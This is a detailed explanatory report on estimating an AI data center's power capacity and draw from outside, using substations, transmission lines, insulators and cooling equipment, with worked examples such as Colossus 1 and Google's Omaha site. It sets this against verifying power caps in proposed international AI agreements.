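# Estimating a data center's power draw from outside, and the problem of private generation

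## What is being measured, and why power matters to AI agreements

A data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, that houses computer servers and the equipment to power and cool them. The largest ones for artificial intelligence now have capacities of around a gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 megawatts), enough for a mid-sized city. Their owners rarely publish how much electricity the data centers use, but outsiders can estimate it. The electricity has to arrive over power lines and through substations, or come from generators on the site, and it has to leave as heat, usually through outdoor cooling equipment.

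Investors, grid planners and neighbors all have reasons to want outside estimates of a data center's power draw. AI governance researchers also hope to use them to check from a distance whether a country or company is keeping to an AI agreement. Such an agreement could set a power cap, which limits the power capacity or power use of a data center or a group of them. A cap is harder to check from outside if a site generates power with its own gas turbines, because that power never crosses the public grid.

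Electricity matters here because it indicates how many AI chips a data center is running, which is harder to observe from outside. Developers train and run AI models on specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and ten times as many chips of one type need roughly ten times the power. The chips sit indoors and look much like other computer hardware, but the machinery that powers and cools them is bulky. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that a cabinet of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, a little over two meters tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts (kW), compared with about 10 kW for a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove heat that concentrated, so liquid carries it out of the building to chillers or cooling towers that a satellite can photograph.

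### From chips to megawatts

Several layers of equipment sit between the chip and the power line, and each adds to the load. A server holds the AI chips together with ordinary processors, memory and networking parts. IT power is the power used by all the servers, storage and networking in the data center. Facility power is everything the data center uses, including cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Ordinary PUE is based on the energy used over a period, typically a year, while peak PUE is the site's facility power capacity divided by its IT power capacity.

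Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents a public database of AI data centers, gives figures for these layers. It estimates IT power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to account for storage and networking outside the AI servers. If an analyst knows only the power of the bare chips, multiplying their total by 1.74 accounts for both the rest of the server and this outside equipment. The default peak PUE is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

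Take 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, and assume 1.2 kW for each bare chip, about what Nvidia specifies for the version in its GB200 systems.

| Layer | Arithmetic | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 100,000 × 1.2 kW | 120 MW |
| AI servers | 120 MW × 1.53 (that is, 1.74 ÷ 1.14) | 183 MW |
| IT power | 183 MW × 1.14 | 209 MW |
| Facility power at peak PUE 1.2 | 209 MW × 1.2 | 251 MW |
| Facility power at peak PUE 1.4 | 209 MW × 1.4 | 292 MW |

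The chips account for less than half of the final figure. At 72 chips per cabinet, the server line comes to about 132 kW per cabinet, which fits the "more than 100 kW" above. This match only checks the arithmetic, because the factor of 1.74 comes from the specifications of the same Nvidia system.

The choice of PUE changes the estimate by 41 MW, and an analyst can make a worse mistake by confusing annual average PUE with peak PUE. Google reported an annual average of 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. Using that figure in the last step would give 228 MW, which is too low for a hot afternoon, when cooling needs the most power and the calculation should use peak PUE.

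Estimating computing capacity from power is less reliable than the reverse, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. To compare sites that use different chips, analysts express capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would match a site's peak performance. In Epoch AI's directory, the largest site by IT power is the data center Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which xAI built and SpaceXAI now runs, has less power (946 MW) but more computing (1,112,000 H100-equivalents), or about 50% more computing per megawatt.

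The amount of computing per megawatt rises over time. Google's site in Omaha has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Power would grow by two thirds while computing rose to about four and a half times its current level. Estimating a site's computing from its power therefore requires some knowledge of which chips are inside, and a cap in megawatts would slow the growth of computing at a site without stopping it.

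### Existence, capacity and draw

An observer may want to find out whether a data center exists at a given place, what its capacity is, or how much power it draws now. Capacity is the most power a site or machine can handle, while draw is the power the site uses at a given time. Even people who know the difference blur the two terms. For example, Epoch AI's directory describes New Carlisle as "drawing 1,037 MW", although the number is an estimate of IT power capacity.

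A data center's average power draw is well below its capacity. The directory covers 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power capacity and 19.6 GW of facility power capacity. According to the directory, average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because chips sit idle and equipment goes down for maintenance. The 96 sites together would therefore draw roughly 12 to 16 GW on average.

Suppose the site with 100,000 GPUs has a peak PUE of 1.4, which gives it 292 MW of facility capacity, and that it runs at 70 percent of capacity on average, or about 205 MW. It would comply with a 250 MW limit on average draw, but it would violate a 250 MW limit on capacity as soon as the equipment was ready to run, even with every server switched off. If the limits were instead 300 MW for capacity and 200 MW for average draw, the site would meet the capacity limit and exceed the average-draw limit.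 An undeclared 6 MW data center could be far below all of these limits and still violate a duty to declare.

Each of these claims depends on different evidence. Analysts establish that a data center exists by searching for it, and they can miss some. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Capacity depends on installed equipment, which changes over months and which an analyst can often count. Draw changes by the hour. A photograph of a cooling tower looks much the same whether the servers are busy or idle, so estimating draw requires a measurement that varies with it.

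### What proposals for AI agreements expect from power

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect training runs that an agreement forbids and data centers that exceed its limits on, for example, computing capacity. The list includes remote sensing and energy monitoring, both under the heading of national technical means. In arms control, that term refers to a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it can use without entering the other party's territory. The paper also uses the term for whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence.

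They expect satellites to identify specialized cooling units, and infrared sensors to detect heat even from a visually concealed site. For energy monitoring, they imagine using either grid data obtained through espionage or devices that measure activity on the grid. They argue that a state that knows a data center's total energy supply with reasonable accuracy can estimate the number of computing operations and judge whether the facility is too large. They add that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. A state that sees only the energy supplied by the grid will also underestimate the facility's size if it has another source of power, and their table of evasion methods includes putting the data center inside a power plant.

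Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more doubtful. They would rather track AI chips from the factory onward than look for data centers, because they worry about distributed training, in which many separate sites cooperate on one model. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use twenty sites of 5,000 each, and each site would need only about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centers in the world already have more than 10 MW of capacity, so a 6 MW cluster could easily be hidden among them. Chips also deliver about 1.6 times more performance per watt each year, so the same amount of computing draws less power and becomes harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart accept that looking for data centers may work for sites of more than about 50,000 chips, which would draw 60 MW at their ratio for the H100.

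This objection is strong against using power to detect secret sites, but much weaker against using it to measure a known site. Nobody needs a search to find a gigawatt campus, and the open questions for a cap on one are its capacity and its power draw. The objection would apply in full to a cap on a whole country's AI data centers, because the estimated total would leave out any site missing from the list.

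*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that gives power a smaller role. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and would have to approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. The draft lists power monitoring as one way to locate existing chips, along with supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Power monitoring alone would not be enough to enforce the 16-chip limit, because sixteen H100s use only about 19 kW (at 1.2 kW each, the ratio implied by Scher and Thiergart's figure), roughly the average load of 18 American homes.

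These proposals set their limits mainly in terms of computing and treat electricity as evidence. A power cap would instead limit the physical quantity that the observer is trying to estimate. The parties would no longer have to argue about how many chips a megawatt represents, but they would have to accept that the computing under the cap grows as chips improve. At a rate of 1.6 times a year, it would grow about fourfold in three years if the owner kept replacing the hardware.

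Some researchers doubt that outsiders can estimate even a data center's power draw. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing behind AI, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from the images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is partly a reply to them. It concedes that satellite images do not show GPUs, but argues that they can verify visible infrastructure and construction progress and support broad estimates of capacity.

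The Federation of American Scientists' best evidence concerns construction. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not appear close to complete until around August. This shows that images can be used to check a company's claims about construction, but it has no bearing on power consumption. The Federation agrees closely with Heim and Pilz about consumption, since it treats estimates from cooling equipment as approximations of capacity, not measurements of operational energy use. Heim and Pilz's doubt is therefore justified for power draw, at least where ordinary photographs are the only evidence, but it is too pessimistic for capacity, which can be estimated roughly.

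### Two balances

Every method of estimating a site's power from outside rests on one of two facts about where energy goes. The first is a balance of electricity:

**Facility power = grid import + private generation − export + storage discharge − storage charging**

Grid import is the power the site draws from the public grid through its meter. Private generation, also called behind-the-meter generation, supplies the site without passing through the utility's meter, either from generators on the site or over a private line. Export is power the site sends to the grid. Storage mostly means batteries, which add to supply when they discharge and to load when they charge.

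If a site imports 150 MW, produces 120 MW in its own turbines, exports nothing and charges its batteries at 20 MW, its facility power is 250 MW. An analyst who can see only the grid connection will estimate 150 MW. All the figures must cover the same moment, or the same period if the analyst works with energy. Some meters report imports minus exports as one net figure, so subtracting exports again would count them twice.

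Grid import equals facility power only when the other terms are zero or cancel out. If a site generates its own power and exports none, its grid import minus any power charging its batteries is a lower bound on its draw. Adding up the capacity of every transformer and generator that could supply a site usually overstates what the site can use, because owners install spare equipment. Many sites have diesel generators that run only when the main supply fails, and Epoch AI notes that owners often size these to carry the whole peak load. Counting them on top of the grid connection would then double the estimate.

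The second balance concerns heat:

**Heat leaving the data center ≈ facility power**

Practically all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, including the power consumed by pumps, fans, lighting and electrical losses. Servers don't lift loads or make products that carry energy away, and the light leaving through their fiber-optic cables carries a negligible amount. Heat output lags behind power draw because water and concrete take time to warm up and cool down, but over a day or so the two closely match.

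A megawatt from a gas turbine warms the servers as much as a megawatt from the grid, so evidence from cooling can reveal a load that grid evidence misses. But the analyst has to separate the turbines' own heat from the data center's. A turbine turns only part of its fuel's energy into electricity and releases most of the rest in its exhaust, so a site with its own gas plant gives off considerably more heat than its facility power alone would produce. Owners can also pump the heat somewhere hard to observe, such as a large body of water, as Wasil and colleagues mention.

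## Estimating grid supply from substations and transmission lines

Grid power reaches a large data center over high-voltage lines that end at a substation on or beside the site, where transformers lower the voltage for the buildings. Each line and transformer can carry a limited amount of power, and most of this equipment stands outdoors, so an analyst who identifies it can calculate the most power the site could import. The analyst traces the lines to the site, infers their voltage, counts the circuits and conductors, and counts and sizes the transformers. The maximum import is the capacity of the lines or of the transformers, whichever is lower.

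### Tracing the lines to the site

OpenStreetMap, a free world map maintained by volunteers, is a good starting point because it includes power lines and substations. US regulators restrict access to detailed grid models, but anyone can still map the towers they see from the road. In *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data*, Britto, Spina and colleagues (2026) used the map and government statistics to build working grid models for the 48 contiguous states. They describe the map's US coverage as substantial for lines of 345 kilovolts (kV) and above, uneven between 69 and 161 kV, and largely absent below 69 kV. A single 161 kV circuit can carry enough power for a 200 MW data center, so some lines that could supply a data center are in the range where coverage is uneven.

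The map is more useful for finding a line than for estimating its capacity. According to Britto and colleagues, about 15 to 30 percent of the US lines have no voltage listed, and several parallel circuits on one route appear as a single line. The map also doesn't include current limits. The analyst needs images for all of this information.

In satellite images with pixels of 50 cm or smaller, a typical US substation looks like a flat gray lot. The Federation of American Scientists advises looking for steel frames, box-shaped transformers, and the metal bars that carry current between pieces of equipment. A switchyard looks similar but generally has no transformers, because it reroutes power without changing the voltage. Following each line beyond the site also helps, because a line that enters a substation on one side and leaves on the other may supply towns farther along. If it does, the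 data center cannot use all of the line's capacity.

### Inferring the voltage

Higher voltages need more space between the conductors and the tower, so the towers are larger and the insulators longer. An insulator holds the live conductor away from the tower. Traditional insulators are strings of ceramic or glass disks, called bells, and the number of bells is a clue to the voltage. The US Department of Agriculture supports rural power lines, and its *Bulletin 1724E-200* recommends the following numbers for wooden structures at sea level. The last column includes the two extra bells it recommends where a line ends.

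| Line voltage | Bells on a straight run | Bells where the line ends |
|---|---|---|
| 115 kV | 7 | 9 |
| 138 kV | 8 | 10 |
| 161 kV | 10 | 12 |
| 230 kV | 12 | 14 |

Twelve insulator bells can mean 230 kV on a straight run or 161 kV at the end of a line. Lines end at substations, where an analyst is most likely to be looking, so it is safer to count the bells on a straight stretch some distance away. USDA also recommends extra bells at sharp bends, and notes that high altitude, pollution or frequent lightning may call for more. Polymer insulators are a single piece, so the analyst has to judge the voltage from their length.

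A standard insulator bell is 5¾ inches (15 cm) tall, half the width of a pixel in the sharpest commercial satellite images, so counting bells requires a photograph from the ground or a drone. Knowing which voltages the local utility uses helps narrow the guess. AEP's *Transmission Planning Reliability Criteria* (2024), from the large US utility American Electric Power, lists 138, 161, 345 and 765 kV as the normal choices for new lines, with 115, 230 or 500 kV for some connections to neighboring utilities. In a region where the utility builds at 161 kV and has no 230 kV lines, twelve bells indicate a 161 kV line.

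### Counting circuits, conductors and transformers

Grid power travels as three alternating currents, or phases, and a circuit has a conductor for each. A tower carrying six conductors usually holds two circuits. The thin wires at the top protect against lightning and do not count toward this total. On lines that carry more current, each phase may be a bundle of two to six conductors side by side. Mistaking a pair for a single conductor would halve the estimate.

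A line's capacity also depends on the thickness of its conductor, which is hard to measure from above. One common size, 795 kcmil in American units (about 400 square millimeters of metal), is 28 mm across, less than a tenth the width of a 30 cm pixel. Unless someone photographs the line from nearby or finds a planning document, the analyst has to assume a conductor typical for the voltage.

Counting a substation's transformers is easier than determining their capacity. Each transformer has a rating in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to the megawatt, but the rating is on a plate that is illegible in satellite images. Analysts can estimate it by comparing the transformer with one of known rating, preferably from the same utility and at the same voltage. Even then, better cooling can give one transformer a higher rating than another of the same size.

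### Calculating what the connection can carry

For a three-phase circuit, the power is:

**Apparent power = √3 × voltage × current**

The voltage is measured between two phases, and the current is the current in each phase. Engineers name lines by this same voltage. A 230 kV circuit at 1,000 amperes (A) carries √3 × 230,000 × 1,000, or about 398 million volt-amperes (398 MVA). At 161 kV the same current would give 279 MVA, so an analyst who mistook a 161 kV line for a 230 kV one would overestimate its capacity by 43 percent.

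Apparent power includes reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing work. To get megawatts, the analyst multiplies apparent power by the power factor, the share of it that does work. At a power factor of 0.95, 398 MVA is about 378 MW.

The current a line can carry is limited mostly by heat. Current warms the conductor, which expands and sags toward the ground. If it gets too hot, the aluminum also loses strength. A line's thermal rating is the current that would bring the conductor to its maximum permitted temperature in assumed weather. Iowa State University's *Transmission Line Design Information*, a set of lecture notes, gives about 860 A for a 795 kcmil conductor at 75 °C, with the air at 25 °C and a wind of two feet per second. At that current, a 230 kV circuit with one such conductor per phase could carry 343 MVA.

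That number depends on the assumed air temperature and the conductor's temperature limit. The notes recommend assuming summer air of 30 to 45 °C, which lowers the rating, but they also mention that a conductor limit of 100 °C is not uncommon, and using that limit raises it. Some operators are starting to recalculate ratings continuously from measured weather, so the same line may have a higher limit on a cold, windy night than on a hot afternoon.

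A transmission line's most limiting element sets its rating, according to a regulatory filing by AEP (2023). That element may be the conductor, its clearance above the ground or the equipment at the line's ends. For example, a thick conductor connected to an undersized switch can carry only what the switch allows. AEP also distinguishes normal ratings from emergency ratings, which permit a higher load for a limited time, though the higher load causes some wear.

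### Long lines and spare capacity

Heat limits the power a line can carry only when the line is short. On longer lines, the voltage drops too far before the wires overheat, and on very long lines, the two ends risk losing synchronism. Engineers express these limits as multiples of the line's surge impedance loading (SIL), the load at which the line produces as much reactive power as it consumes. SIL equals the voltage squared divided by the line's surge impedance, typically about 400 ohms for a single overhead circuit. At 230 kV, that gives about 132 MW.

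Notes from Iowa State University reproduce a standard planning curve that puts the limit at about 3 times SIL for short lines, 2.1 times at 100 miles and 0.75 times at 500 miles. By this curve, a 230 kV line could carry about 397 MW over a short distance, 278 MW over 100 miles and 99 MW over 500 miles. The notes describe the curve as a planning guide, not an exact relationship. The last stretch of line into a data center is usually short enough for the thermal rating to apply, but if the nearest strong part of the grid is 100 miles away, the limit on the long upstream line determines how much power can reach the site.

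Utilities also keep some spare capacity so that supply continues if one line or transformer fails, a rule engineers call the N-1 criterion. Suppose a site has two 230 kV circuits rated at 1,000 A each and four transformers that the analyst estimates at 150 MVA each.

| Equipment | Everything working | One element out of service |
|---|---|---|
| Two 230 kV circuits | 797 MVA | 398 MVA |
| Four transformers | 600 MVA | 450 MVA |
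| Limit on import | 600 MVA | 398 MVA |

When all the equipment is working, the transformers limit the site's imports to about 570 MW at a power factor of 0.95. If a circuit fails, the remaining one limits imports to about 378 MW. *Modelling the High-Voltage Grid Using Open Data for Europe and Beyond* (2024) allows for such failures more simply, by multiplying each line's capacity by 0.7. That may be reasonable in a dense network, where power can take many routes, but here it would give the two circuits a combined capacity of 558 MVA, far more than one of them can carry alone.

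The lower figure is the better guess at what a utility would promise. The higher one is safer for checking a power cap, because a data center could import more than 378 MW for most of the year if it agreed to cut its load, or start its backup generators, whenever a line failed.

### How well capacity estimates have done

There is little evidence on how accurate these estimates are. *Automated Extraction of Energy Systems Information from Remotely Sensed Data* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reviews 185 papers, published up to March 2020, that apply machine learning to aerial and satellite images. Of these, 72 deal with transmission and distribution, mostly locating lines, towers and insulators or looking for damage. The most relevant one sorts insulator strings by voltage, into 220, 330 and 550 kV. None of the transmission studies the review describes estimates how much power a line can carry.

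Most of the studies also used images from drones or other aircraft, and their accuracy is hard to compare because they share no test set. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2020, so newer software would probably find more of the equipment, but it would still need the current rating, which the images don't show.

The European study calculated line capacities for a model of the continent's high-voltage grid drawn from OpenStreetMap, using the three-phase formula with a standard current for each voltage. The length of circuits in each country had a correlation of 0.998 with official statistics. For capacity across regional borders, the correlation was only 0.85 with an older model taken from the grid operators' public map. Both models come from maps, so even a perfect match would not have proved the capacities right. According to the study, only the operators have the real grid data.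 Errors on single lines can cancel out over a whole country, but not for one data center with two lines.

Among these studies, only the Federation of American Scientists tested the method at an AI data center, Colossus 1 in Memphis. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a satellite image marking two substations for the site, an existing one labeled 8 MW and a future one labeled 150 MW. An image from October 2025 shows a third substation, which the utility had not labeled. It is roughly the same size as the 150 MW one, so the Federation inferred that it could also provide about 150 MW.

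The utility's own figures agree. In May 2025 the utility announced that it was supplying the site with 150 MW, 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one, and that it was building another substation to supply a further 150 MW. The Federation takes the difference between 142 and 150 MW as a sign that exact estimates may not be feasible.

That difference is probably not an error in the method. The 142 MW looks like what remained of a 150 MW allotment after the old substation had supplied its 8 MW, so the new substation may be able to handle more. Both of the utility's figures are amounts of power it supplied or planned to supply, not transformer ratings. The conditions were also unusually easy, since the same utility had built a substation of known size for the same customer nearby and had announced the answer five months before the date of the image. The result supports comparing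 a substation with a known neighbor, but one case cannot provide a margin of error, and an analyst looking at an isolated site abroad would have no such neighbor.

### What the count can miss or wrongly include

Some substations are indoors. Epoch AI notes that in China a rectangular building often covers them, with cables coming out of it. The Federation describes indoor substations in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where the building helps control the temperature. An analyst can still count the lines going in, but the roof hides the transformers.

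Buried cables are a bigger problem, because the analyst may not know they exist. Missing one makes the calculated limit too low, so a site could exceed a power cap even though its visible equipment seems unable to supply that much. Laying a cable usually means digging a trench, so older images taken during construction may show that a cable went in, but they won't show its rating.

Shared equipment leads to the opposite error, a limit that is too high. A substation next to a data center may also serve a factory or a suburb, or may not serve the data center at all. At Colossus 1, the old substation belonged to the utility and supplied only 8 MW to the site. That figure came from the utility, not from the image.

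Finally, utilities and developers often build a connection years before the servers arrive, because lines and transformers have long lead times and a campus grows in stages. A site may therefore use only a small part of its capacity, even when the capacity estimate is correct. For example, the October 2025 image of Colossus 1 would have supported an estimate of about 300 MW for the two large substations whether or not the second had been switched on.

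### Why the result is a ceiling on grid import

If the analyst has found every connection and chosen generous ratings, the calculation gives a ceiling on grid import. In the example above, the lines and transformers would look much the same whether the site imported nothing or 570 MW. If the ceiling is below a power cap and the site has no other source of power, the site must be complying. A ceiling above the cap shows only that the site could be exceeding it.

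The condition about other sources is hard to meet. Colossus 1 also had gas turbines, which an estimate based on its substations would miss. According to Epoch AI, data centers that start on private generation almost always connect to the grid at some point, so a large substation is no evidence that a site has stopped generating its own power.

The CIA once estimated a site's electricity consumption by studying power lines, but it needed to know much more than their capacity. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how Charles Reeves, who had worked for the Boston Edison power company, began in 1958 with a magazine photograph of a Soviet control room. The censor had taped over the names and meters on the room's wall diagram of the Urals grid. Reeves recognized one power station by the way its lines connected and others by their number of generators. He checked these identifications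 against about a hundred Soviet publications, reports from returned prisoners of war, and balloon photographs in which the width of a forest clearing showed how many lines ran through it.

An April 1959 estimate put the power supply to a uranium enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent, delivered over seven 110 kV lines and three 220 kV lines. A U-2 spy plane photographed the plant that July, and analysts concluded from the pictures that the estimate was about 10 percent too high. Their check was also an estimate, since nobody had access to a meter.

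Estimating the plant's supply from the capacity of the lines would have been much less accurate. If each line had been a single circuit rated at 860 A, like the American conductor above, together they could have carried about 2,100 MVA, more than twice Reeves's estimate. Reeves got closer because he started from the output of the power stations and calculated how it would divide among the lines. He had also established that one large station existed only to supply the enrichment plant and another nuclear site. A data center on a public grid shares its power stations with many other customers, so an analyst needs other evidence to estimate its draw, such as the load data that grid operators publish.

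## Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

Substations and power lines limit only what a site can take from the grid, but nearly all the power a data center uses, whatever its source, has to leave as heat. Most large AI data centers release that heat through machines on the roof or beside the building. An analyst can identify and count these machines to estimate the site's cooling capacity, the most heat they can remove, and then use that to estimate the power capacity of the servers inside.

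### How the equipment removes heat

Inside the building, water or another coolant carries heat away from the servers. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the equipment that then passes the heat to the outside air.

The simplest machine is a dry cooler. Warm water runs through a coil while fans blow outside air across it, so the water can't get colder than the air. A chiller is a large refrigerator, so it can cool water below the outside air temperature. A liquid refrigerant absorbs heat from the data center's water and evaporates. A compressor then squeezes the vapor, which makes it hotter than the outside air. The vapor releases its heat in the condenser and turns back into liquid, and a valve lowers its pressure so the cycle can repeat.

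An air-cooled chiller sits outdoors and blows air over its condenser. A water-cooled chiller usually sits indoors and passes its heat to a second water loop that runs to a cooling tower. The tower sprays the water over a porous material while a fan moves air through it, and some of the water evaporates. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2,400 kilojoules, whereas warming a kilogram of air by 10 °C removes about 10 kilojoules. A tower can therefore remove far more heat than a dry cooler that moves the same amount of air.

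Large towers have several compartments, called cells, each usually with its own fan. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give the capacities below for large units.

| Equipment | Appearance from above | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Long box with a grid of small fans | About 2 MW |
| Dry cooler | Usually a similar box with a grid of fans | Up to 2 MW |
| Cooling tower | Large block with one wide fan per cell | 7 to 8 MW per cell |
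| Water-cooled chiller | Usually hidden indoors | 15 to 20 MW |

In an image with 30 cm pixels, a cooling tower fan 5.5 m across is about 18 pixels wide and easy to recognize. Chiller fans are often a little under a meter across, or about three pixels. The Federation of American Scientists warns that chiller fans are generally distinct only in images sharper than 30 cm, but Epoch AI counts them in its best images. It identified the machines at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as air-cooled chillers because each long box had 24 fans. Backup generators also stand in rows of boxes, but they don't have fans on top.

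Forced-draft cooling towers are harder to spot in satellite images. The fan is at the side or bottom, so only a metal grid and perhaps some pipes are visible from above. These towers make up as much as 40 percent of the cooling tower market, according to Barth, Menberg and colleagues in *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images* (2025).

### From fans to megawatts

Fans are a useful clue because equipment that cools with dry air obeys a simple equation:

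**Heat removed = mass of air per second × specific heat of air × rise in air temperature**

Removing 1 MW of heat takes about 100 kg of air per second if the air warms by 10 °C. An image shows the number and width of a machine's fans, but not their speed or the temperature rise. To estimate capacity without these, Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted regressions, which are formulas that predict a machine's capacity from visible features. The main feature for air-cooled chillers is the number of fans. Epoch AI has a separate model for cooling towers, and across equipment types it also uses fan diameter and the floor space a unit covers.

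The analyst identifies the type of equipment, counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans if the model needs their diameter. The regression then gives the capacity of one unit, and two formulas convert it to power:

**IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**Facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

Cooling overhead is the ratio of cooling capacity to IT power. It is more than 1 because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lights. Epoch AI places total cooling capacity between IT power and facility power, so the overhead should lie between 1 and the peak PUE.

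Suppose a site has 100 air-cooled chillers of 2 MW each, for a total of 200 MW of cooling, and a peak PUE of 1.4. With an overhead of 1.15, its IT power is 174 MW and its facility power is 243 MW. If the analyst knew nothing about the overhead, IT power could be anywhere from 143 to 200 MW, and facility power from 200 to 280 MW.

The right overhead depends partly on how manufacturers rate their equipment. A chiller's rating includes the heat it removes from the data center's water, but not the heat its own compressor adds. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe an air-cooled chiller that removes 2 MW of heat while using 0.5 MW of electricity, so it releases 2.5 MW to the air. A cooling tower connected to a water-cooled chiller must also remove the compressor's heat. Tower capacity should therefore be closer to facility power, and air-cooled chiller capacity closer to IT power.

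The default peak PUEs of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others need checking. The same chiller draws 0.5 MW, a quarter of the heat it removes, when measured with outside air at 35 °C. A data center that relied on such chillers at full load would have a PUE of at least 1.25 in that weather, before any electrical losses. The default of 1.4 may also be low for some sites. Epoch AI bases that figure on an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more and an estimate of 1.35 for a typical rented facility, although it expects peak PUE to be slightly higher than the average. It replaces the defaults when it has evidence that a site is different.

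### Google's data center in Omaha

Epoch AI's published example is a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, and Epoch AI reports that its model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. It compares this with a permit document that lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

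**144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW**

The two results differ by less than 1 percent, but they seem to describe different equipment. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft document for the site's air permit, assigns the 144,480 gallons per minute to 14 towers at two buildings. Each tower has two cells, and each cell handles 5,160 gallons per minute, which converts to about 7.6 MW. Seven towers would have a capacity of about 106 MW, half of what Epoch AI reports for the building in its image.

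The 210.5 MW figure is most likely the model's total for both buildings, mistakenly given in the caption as the figure for one. Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 MW of IT power per building, which would make little sense if each had 210 MW of cooling. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also arrive at about 7 MW per cell for a group of Google data centers where 28 cells serve an IT load of roughly 200 MW.

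The backup generators support the same conclusion. The fact sheet lists 81 large diesel engines for the two buildings, with a combined fuel input of about 590 MW. If they convert 40 percent of that into electricity, as large diesels typically do, they can supply around 236 MW. That is enough for two buildings with 106 MW of cooling each, but far too little for two with 210 MW each.

If this explanation is right, the model matched the permit closely, but if it really produced 210.5 MW from seven towers, its estimate was too high by a factor of two. Anyone who repeats the method should check which buildings a permit covers before comparing it with an image. The Omaha permit isn't in Google's name. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Public Notice* identifies the applicant as Westwood Solutions LLC, but it also gives a street address that an analyst can compare with the map.

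The directory lists 158 MW of IT power for the first two buildings, or 190 MW of facility power at the default peak PUE of 1.2. Their cooling towers can remove about 20 MW more heat than that. Some towers may be spares, or the site's peak PUE may be higher than the default.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI found from manufacturers' specifications that a machine's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on the conditions under which it runs (its operating point). TechSpot, a technology news site that covered the project, attributes the uncertainty to fan speed. Owners can save power by running fans slowly, because a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed. Slowing a fan by 10 percent cuts its power use by 27 percent. An owner may therefore buy more machines than necessary and run their fans slowly.

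Chillers can similarly be run below their maximum capacity. Trane's *High-Efficiency Cooling for the 1GW AI Factory*, a design published by a large equipment maker, includes a chiller that can remove up to 850 tons of heat (3.0 MW). Trane suggests limiting it to 730 tons (2.6 MW) to make it more efficient, which would not change how it looks from above.

Epoch AI has not seen errors as large as a factor of two in practice. It calls its estimates "near-perfect" in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, the model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of that value.

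These comparisons are weaker than an independent test. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations, so the range of 77 to 118 percent partly shows how well the model fits data used to tune it. Some of the reference values are also estimates. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a more useful figure for a new site. For an estimate of 200 MW, that means a range of 143 to 280 MW.

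Barth and colleagues tested this approach outside the AI industry. They trained software to find cooling equipment in aerial images and built regressions much like Epoch AI's to estimate capacity, using the number of fans for air-cooled chillers and the footprint for cooling towers. They then compared the predictions with the known capacities of 36 chillers at a German research campus and 596 cooling towers in Manhattan.

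| Equipment | True total | Error in the total | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chillers | 14.9 MW | 7.7 percent too high | 18.5 percent |
| Cooling towers | 2.3 GW | 23 percent too high | 48 percent |

The average deviation is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the true total. It is larger than the error in the total because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in the total. The method did better on large chillers, with no error over 25 percent for those above 400 kW, but it generally overestimated the capacity of cooling towers above 16 MW. The two-cell towers in Omaha are about that size, so an analyst who relied on footprint alone could easily overestimate a data center's capacity.

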